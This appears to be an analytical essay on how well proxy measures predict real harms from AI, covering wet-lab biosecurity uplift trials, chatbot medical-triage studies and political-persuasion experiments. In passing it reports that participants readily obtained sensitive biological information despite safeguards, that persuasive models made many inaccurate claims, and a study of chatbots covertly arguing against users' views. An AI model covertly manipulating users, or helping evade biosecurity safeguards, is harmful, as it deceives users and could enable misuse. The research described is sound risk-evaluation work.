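A lead at 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has completed the first four, so a group that gets a few more people started will tend to stay ahead for several steps. A better measure is how far each participant got. By that measure, Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is decent evidence of a benefit.

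Each task also had a milestone, a partial success that the team had defined in advance. In DNA assembly, more people reached the milestone with AI than without it, but fewer completed the task. In virus production, slightly fewer people reached the milestone with AI, but more completed the task. These differences were small and could be due to chance. Still, judging by the milestones would have given the wrong direction for the final result in both tasks.

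Similarly, some cancer drugs shrank more tumors without clearly prolonging life. In the laboratory, a similar gap may arise partly because AI helps most with getting started. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI made their first request for materials sooner but asked for the right ones about as often as the other group. Help with finding a method and starting work is useful, but it won't raise the completion rate if most people fail later.

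The main outcome may also have depended on a handful of unusually able people. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at these two tasks were unrelated, we would expect about two people in each group to complete the sequence, given the rates in the table. But four people in one group and five in the other did, presumably because the same few people were good at both tasks. Random assignment could easily have put one or two more of them in either group.

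### Four completions against five

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. With two more completions, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

Hong and colleagues did not show, or claim to show, that AI made novices worse at laboratory work, so their result is very different from the reversal in CAST, which showed that the drugs killed people. Their trial is better evidence against a very large benefit. Its interval excludes the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of the smallest effect of concern, but a doubling is well within it.

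The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, much higher than those observed. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

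Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. But it uses far more of the data, and a modest benefit fits the cell-growing result and the lead in the intermediate steps better than no benefit does.

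The results of an earlier pilot also leaned toward a benefit from AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. They had three days to make bacteria produce a particular protein.

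Three of the five people with AI passed every step on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least that much about one time in four. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers then analyzed the samples and confirmed the protein for only three people with AI and two without, so one person in each group had passed every step but failed to make the protein. The pilot also can't show how far novices would get alone, because experts helped participants who were stuck.

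Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt anyone can repeat such studies for every new model. They suggest running a few large ones to learn where AI helps people in the laboratory, then writing benchmark questions about those points. This would at least tie the questions to difficulties novices really have.

Even a much larger version of Active Site's trial could not establish a trial-level association. Participants could switch among models as they liked, so the trial gives only one comparison, between having AI and not having it. Researchers would have to compare many models and see whether those with higher VCT scores also gave novices more help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the fourfold gain at a computer with the small gain in the laboratory and suggests that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work. That is plausible, but the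 two studies also differed in their participants and in how difficult their tasks were.

### Lack of skill or bad advice

Many people saw the trial as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. This fits the view, since it may be easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it than by reading instructions. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that working scientists also say AI helps them less in the laboratory, though they use it a great deal.

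A later analysis of the same trial found another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers from the nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND read participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The researchers focused on an early part of the DNA task in which participants had to choose the right materials. This part needs no manual skill, and a model with the right information should be able to solve it.

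Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Many participants, however, had requested the right items along with others, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what people used in their final attempt, and found that 33 had the right materials and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. The earlier count gave 12 in 56, or 21%, which made the bench work seem to be where the difficulty lay.

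That figure may be too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. But their recount does show that one of the trial's intermediate endpoints was faulty. Requesting the right materials was a poor surrogate for choosing them, because a participant could pass by asking for extra items.

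The recount also implies that the test scores were a poor guide to the advice novices would get, not only to their laboratory skill, because models that had outscored virologists on a written test often gave novices wrong advice on a written problem. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the facts that matter. A novice may leave out an essential fact and then fail to notice that the answer is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written requests much worse than 2026 models do.

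### From a laboratory task to an outbreak

Completing the core sequence is still far from causing an outbreak. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. The virus they produced can't replicate by itself and is easier to make than influenza. Someone planning an attack would face the difficulties this trial left out, as well as others that no ethical trial can include. The trial's main outcome is therefore also a surrogate, and no randomized evidence connects it to the target harm.

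The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, instead asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how many novices in each group would complete the core sequence. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their predictions, which were made before the results were known.

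| Median forecast | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI, so they seem to have underestimated how hard their work is for a beginner. The comparison between groups is rough, though, because there were only 17 virologists.

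Respondents plainly overestimated how often novices would succeed, but it is unclear whether they also overestimated AI's effect. Their median forecasts of 27% with AI and 12% without it imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. The trial's confidence interval extends up to 2.62, so it doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the trial's result, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six of them lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

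The respondents then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core sequence. Their median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.7% in that case, 0.3% if success stayed at about 5%, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

These answers fit a simple pattern. Suppose a share *f* of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest is unaffected by it. Multiplying their success by *k* then multiplies the risk by

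1 − *f* + *kf*.

With *f* at one third, a fivefold rise in success multiplies the risk by 2.3, from 0.3% to 0.7%. A tenfold rise multiplies it by 4, to 1.2%, which is close to the 1.3% that respondents gave. So they answered roughly as if a third of the risk came from people whose chances of success depend on the skills tested in the trial, and the rest from accidents, experts, governments and other sources.

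This shows that the respondents consider the trial relevant to outbreaks, but not that they are right. At a risk of 0.7% a year, such an outbreak would happen about once in 140 years, and at 0.3% about once in 330, so there won't be enough outbreaks to find out which forecast was better. Blood pressure became a validated surrogate because investigators ran many trials that counted strokes. Here a panel's opinion takes the place of those trials, and the panelists disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

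The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a lower median estimate of the risk than the whole panel, 0.18% at first and 0.10% after the result. Their record is some reason to trust their forecasts of what novices can do in a laboratory, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of outbreaks, which nobody has a record of predicting.

### Objections to the trial

Some biosecurity writers think that novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist who lacks one skill may get more from a model than a beginner who lacks them all, and would be better at spotting its mistakes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific degrees. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for research that could have supported the development of such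 weapons. These are only the cases that the company detected and chose to publish, so they can't be used to estimate what share of dangerous users are scientists. But they are evidence that the trial left out people whose use of AI already worries a developer.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would start an epidemic if able to. That gives 200 such people among 200 million adults, and an expected 0.2 among 200,000 trained biologists. A model would add 0.02 expected outbreaks if it raised each novice's chance of success from zero to 1 in 10,000, and the same number if it raised each biologist's chance from 10% to 20%. Either novices or biologists could matter more, depending on figures that nobody has. A trial with 77 people in each group would have almost no chance of detecting a success rate of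 1 in 10,000, so it could miss all the danger from novices in this example.

Researchers studied novices first partly because they were easier to study. Righetti, who helped run the trial, expects studies of experts to be substantially harder, since expert teams are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Until someone runs those studies, applying Active Site's result to trained biologists would be like applying CAST's result to patients who had never had a heart attack.

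Other critics say that the participants used the models badly. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have allowed a model to identify what was going wrong. In the computer study, models often outscored the novices they were helping, which supports this criticism. Participants also received hourly pay, and a committed attacker might work harder and for longer than eight weeks.

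However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is weak evidence because the trial did not randomize how much people used the models. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit. The trial measured the effect of giving ordinary beginners access to AI, which is the right measure for a company that expects most misuse to come from them. That estimate is too low for anyone worried about skilled users, or about easier tools that other companies may later build on the same model.

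The objection that the trial's models were old is harder to answer. According to METR, developers released four new frontier models while the trial was still running, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. A trial with current models might well find more uplift, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. Their own comparison covers the models' advice and not what novices would do with it, so it is another surrogate, though closer to laboratory work than the VCT.

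After learning the result, the forecasters expected slow change. They predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core sequence if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Their first predictions had been too high, and they may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expect.

Righetti wants new trials about twice a year, with benchmarks filling the gaps between them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of creating two biology benchmarks, the VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). But a company can rerun a benchmark on its next model before release, while a trial takes months.

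### How Anthropic sets its thresholds

Developers have to decide in the meantime whether to release models. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. The lower one concerns help with known kinds of weapon, and the higher one concerns help with new kinds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated the higher threshold by August.

A model crosses the higher threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare experts needed to design and deploy a new weapon. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic concluded that the model could not fill that role. An outside review by MCNAIR found that this judgment depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for the threshold since May. Automated tests are of little use here once models outscore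 the experts, because every new model passes them.

A model with a dangerous ability can still be released, just as a drug can still be approved after a positive QT study. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. For the public version, the intervention to evaluate is therefore the model together with its safeguards. Active Site's trial did not test that combination, because its participants used models without safety classifiers. The computer study provides some evidence, but only about older models. Nearly 90% of its participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

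## Medical exam scores and the advice people take from chatbots

Chatbots can do harm in a much more ordinary way than helping to start an outbreak. Someone might describe a bad headache to a chatbot, misjudge the illness, and stay home when they need a hospital, or go to a hospital for something that would have cleared up by itself. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a survey in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

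Researchers usually estimate the harm from chatbots' medical advice using substitutes that leave out the person who has to act on the advice. They give the model questions from medical licensing exams, grade its answers to written cases, or have a second model play the patient.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone at home with symptoms, whose causes ranged from a cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

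Participants read up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

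| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer names one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

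The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group named one in at most about 48% of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all answers on this were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The difference between groups of this size has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

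Naming the illness was a poor surrogate for choosing care, even within this one trial. The gap between models and people was large for naming the illness (about 95% versus 34%) but much smaller for choosing care (an average of 56% versus about 44%), and for Llama 3 the gap in choosing care could be due to chance. The choice of care is closer to the target harm, since a person can go to the emergency department in time without knowing what is wrong. People did worse at naming conditions with a chatbot than with a search engine, but their choices of care showed no such harm.

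### How the right answer got lost

Some of the loss happened because people did not give the models enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

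People were also bad at picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking suggestions at random. The scoring makes this loss look somewhat larger than it was, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and a shorter list has fewer chances to match.

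Raman and colleagues reanalyzed the trial to see how much each step contributed to the gap. When the models received a single message written by a participant instead of the doctors' text, their accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. In a full conversation it fell to 64%. The remaining 30 points were lost between the model's replies and the person's answer. By these figures, a benchmark that used real people's messages and longer conversations could detect about half of the gap, but detecting the rest would require a study of people making decisions. These proportions come from one trial and could be quite different with other models, which is one reason Raman and colleagues want every health benchmark to state its assumptions.

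### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also tested two of the surrogates. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a bank of medical licensing questions, that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. For each scenario, they compared a model's score on the matching questions with the results of people who used that model, and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

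Some of these scores are based on very few questions. Only six covered tinnitus, so a single answer changes that score by 17 percentage points. Noise this large could hide a moderate correlation, but it would not explain why the models scored so much higher than people.

For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o instructed to act as patients without medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the real participants' rates. A surrogate that is too optimistic can still be useful if its error is constant, because researchers can subtract it. But the simulated patients' error varied between scenarios. In scenarios where they did 10 points better, real people did not improve by the same 10 points. They did only 2 to 3 points better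 at choosing care, depending on the model, and no better at naming conditions.

The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. A likely reason is that models playing patients tend to be polite, orderly and medically coherent, as *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) describes. *VeriSim* (2026) makes them messier by adding communication problems to the patient's side of the conversation, and human raters gave the results 4.05 out of 5 for realism. But conversations that seem realistic to raters can still fail to predict where real people go wrong, so comparing the simulations with human results is the better check.

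Both of Bean and colleagues' tests compare scenarios, and three models are too few to estimate a trial-level association. The rankings are not encouraging. When tested alone, Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions. It was the best in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The margins of error overlap, so this order could be due to chance.

### Newer models and real symptoms

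The Oxford researchers collected their data in 2024, and developers have since released several generations of better models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, but all three models still underestimated the urgency of some cases. Such results show that models have improved when tested on their own, but people benefit only if the models receive the facts and people use the replies well.

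There is good evidence that a chatbot can get more of the facts by asking for them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study that randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do, and four interviewed the user. Among the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the interviewing versions included that diagnosis in their top five suggestions in roughly three quarters of cases, and were about 28% more accurate than the user-led version.

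The interview probably caused the improvement, but the absolute accuracy is less certain. Fewer than one participant in ten reported a diagnosis, and some of them had already been diagnosed when they opened the chat, which may have affected how they described their symptoms. The study also scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people concluded from it, so it does not cover the half of the Oxford gap that arose after the model replied.

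A trial by Kopka and colleagues does measure people's choices. Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) report in *From Advice to Action* that a purpose-built diagnostic tool raised the share of laypeople who chose the right level of care from 53.2% to 64.5%. The share of self-care cases that people recognized nearly tripled, and they did not underestimate urgency more often. People using the tool changed their assessment of urgency in 27% of cases, compared with 17% for those using a general-purpose LLM.

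Two other Google studies were closer to ordinary care but measured less of what matters here. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians watching the chats never had to stop one for a preset safety reason. With only 98 chats, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%, and the study had no comparison group. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) measured another surrogate, how prepared people felt for an appointment, and found that they felt better prepared after using a structured chatbot than after using a basic one.

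The gap seems to have narrowed for tools that interview their users. But none of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison with a current general-purpose chatbot, so they do not show whether people who use one now choose better care than people who use a search engine.

### From a choice on paper to a patient's health

Participants in the Oxford trial were not ill, so they could not feel whether the pain was getting worse, and a wrong answer would not harm them. The way researchers ask the question can also change the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared two ways of presenting the same cases to five models, including GPT-5.2. The models chose the right urgency in 63.6% of cases when they had to follow a fixed answer format and in 70.1% when the question was worded naturally. This makes it harder to interpret an alarming figure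 such as the one in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which used 60 written cases and no patients and found that OpenAI's health chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

People's stated plans are also a weak guide to what they do. Cotte and colleagues studied 1,470 adults who used Ada Health's symptom checker in the app of a Portuguese hospital network. They asked people about their plans before and after the assessment, then checked health records for the next 14 days and sent a survey to those with no recorded visit. Of the 659 people whose post-assessment plan and behavior were both known, only 45% sought the level of care they had chosen. Agreement between plans and behavior was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

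This matters because the main outcome in trials like Oxford's is a stated choice. In the Portuguese study, a panel of doctors judged about 30% of people's plans appropriate before the assessment and 35% just after it, but judged 64% of their later actions appropriate. Measuring only plans would have shown a small improvement. The study had no control group, so the further improvement can't be credited to the symptom checker. People also saw links for booking appointments after stating their plans, and their symptoms may have changed before they sought care.

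The symptom checker recommended the most appropriate urgency in 77% of the cases that the panel reviewed. Good advice did not predict appropriate behavior in Cotte and colleagues' regression, but the regression adjusted for what people planned to do after reading the advice. If advice works by changing plans, that adjustment removes most of its effect from the estimate, and the result is not good evidence that the quality of advice hardly matters.

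Data on health outcomes are more limited. Five of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned later needed emergency care, as did 13 of the 132 who had gone straight to the emergency department. The second group was probably already sicker, so the comparison does not show that the first group chose safely. The records also missed many hospital admissions because patients were often admitted to public hospitals.

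The best outcome data come from a tool that advises clinicians. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without an LLM and followed 9,691 patients. Experts graded the clinical notes, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the LLM. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the LLM and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

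The grades clearly improved, but it is uncertain whether the patients did better. Hospitalizations and deaths would be more convincing outcomes, but Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial of a chatbot for the public would have the same problem.

### Estimating the links between measures

This harm is still far easier to study than an outbreak. People consult chatbots about symptoms every day, so researchers can observe what they do next, and experiments can use fictional illnesses, which endanger nobody. The studies can be cheap. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, not counting staff, doctors and software, whereas the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Testing models without people is even cheaper. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared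 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, with ten attempts at each.

Researchers could therefore estimate a trial-level association of the kind that cancer researchers use. Suppose they gave each of 20 models to 300 people, with two scenarios per person. At the Oxford rate, payments to the 6,000 participants would come to £13,500. Each model would supply one point on a plot, with its exam score on one axis and the share of its users who chose the right care on the other. That share would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the models' true effects varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect surrogate would have an observed R² of about

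5² / (5² + 2²) = 0.86,

which leaves plenty of room to tell a good surrogate from a useless one. If the true effects varied by only 2 points, the limit would be 0.5, but then it would hardly matter which model people used.

The estimate would need updating as models and users change, just as the colorectal cancer estimate did. It would also cover only hypothetical choices. To connect those choices with behavior and health, researchers could combine two existing designs. They could randomly assign users of a health app to different versions of a chatbot, as Breda and colleagues did, and then follow the users' medical records, as Cotte and colleagues did.

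## Opinion change after a chatbot conversation and later behavior

Fewer than half of the patients in the Portuguese study sought the level of care they had planned to seek. People's political opinions may predict their behavior just as poorly. The target harm is manipulation that changes how people vote, how they spend money or what they believe for years. Researchers rarely measure these outcomes. They usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, have them talk with a chatbot that argues for it, and ask again a few minutes later.

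This surrogate doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest argument, because an opinion scale can record the same shift after either one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them.

### What makes a model persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led or co-led the largest experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the first set, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. A model's effect is the difference in average final agreement between the people it tried to persuade and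 a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for an August 2024 version of the same model. The developer's later training thus made more difference than model size, since a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added only about 1.6 points. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, while those told only to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3.

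The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's model.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a byproduct of making so many claims.

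### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

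| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in opinion change.

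A further experiment measured donations of real money, comparing AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

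AI beat the canvassers on both opinion and donations. But the donation experiment used only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, with one tactic, so it can't show whether the models or tactics that change opinion most also increase donations most. The researchers picked the model because it had done best on opinion, but told it to explain what a donation would achieve, a tactic that had worked well for changing behavior in earlier research.

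### Do the same tactics change opinions and actions?

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models argue for real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and submitted their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

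The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of conversation, giving 15 conditions. The second compared eight tactics. The researchers plotted each condition's effect on support for the petition against its effect on signing, which is the test for trial-level association. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. The second correlation corresponds to an R² of 0.03, the same as for complete response in breast cancer.

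Both correlations are uncertain because they rest on so few points, with 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Under the German limits for cancer surrogates, opinion change would be an invalid surrogate in the first experiment, and its validity would be unclear in the second. The first experiment had only about 430 people per condition, so chance could have hidden a moderate relation. Chance is a weaker explanation in the second experiment, where the tactics' effects on signing varied about three times as much as chance alone would produce.

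The results for particular tactics also suggest that effects on opinion and on signing really do differ. In the first experiment, giving people information about the petition's subject moved support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by about the same amount, 12 points compared with 13. In the second, this tactic was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for raising signing, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the tactics raised it by 23.7.

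Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already supported it. A split like this is one possible cause of the surrogate paradox. People who already support a petition may need encouragement to sign more than they need another reason to agree.

Measuring only opinion change could therefore give false reassurance about a safeguard. If a company stopped its model from packing political conversations with facts, then going by the first petition experiment, the measured effect on opinion might fall by almost two thirds while the effect on signing hardly changed.

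The published correlations are for petitions. The first experiment also measured donations, which rose by 4.9% of the bonus on offer, and information had no special advantage for donations either. But both actions require little effort or money, and neither is a vote, so each is still a surrogate for most of the target harm.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments paid people to have a conversation in which the model argued for something. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one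 openly persuasive conversation.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The third group works like the positive control in a QT study, showing that these participants could change their minds on this policy and that the survey could detect it, so poor measurement does not explain the small covert effect.

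The covert effect might be zero or somewhat larger than the estimate. If the groups were equal in size and people's earlier opinions predicted their later ones well (a correlation of 0.8), the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations. Even the estimate plus that margin would be less than a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

Hiding the intent to persuade probably did not itself make the arguments weaker, and if anything it should help. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change how persuasive it was. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing the intent reduced persuasion on UK policy issues where AI had already proved persuasive.

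A more likely explanation is that the policy rarely came up with the covert chatbot, since people use chatbots for recipes and spreadsheets more than for economic policy. If only one participant in ten had raised the subject, an average effect of 0.034 would mean an effect of 0.34 on those people, nearly as large as that of the open conversation. The average over all users is still the right figure for estimating harm from this kind of covert use, and the usual experiment would have overstated it by a factor of 10 to 20. However, the outcome was still opinion on one policy, not behavior.

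### Why opinion shifts may overstate the threat

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. People must receive a message before they can accept it, and most experiments measure only acceptance.

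Most attempts to change opinion with a chatbot may fail at the first step, getting people to talk to it. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), the Chinese news site Huxiu's summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. If a conversation moves opinion by 12.9 points, the average effect over all 8,000 is about 0.12 points. Willingness must depend a good deal on who asks and how. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the UK were less willing to take part when the outreach was meant to persuade them. The US result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

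The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

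The fading of opinion change after a chatbot conversation matters most for lasting beliefs. It offers less protection in an election, because a campaign can time its conversations for the final week, and no protection against a donation that someone makes on the spot.

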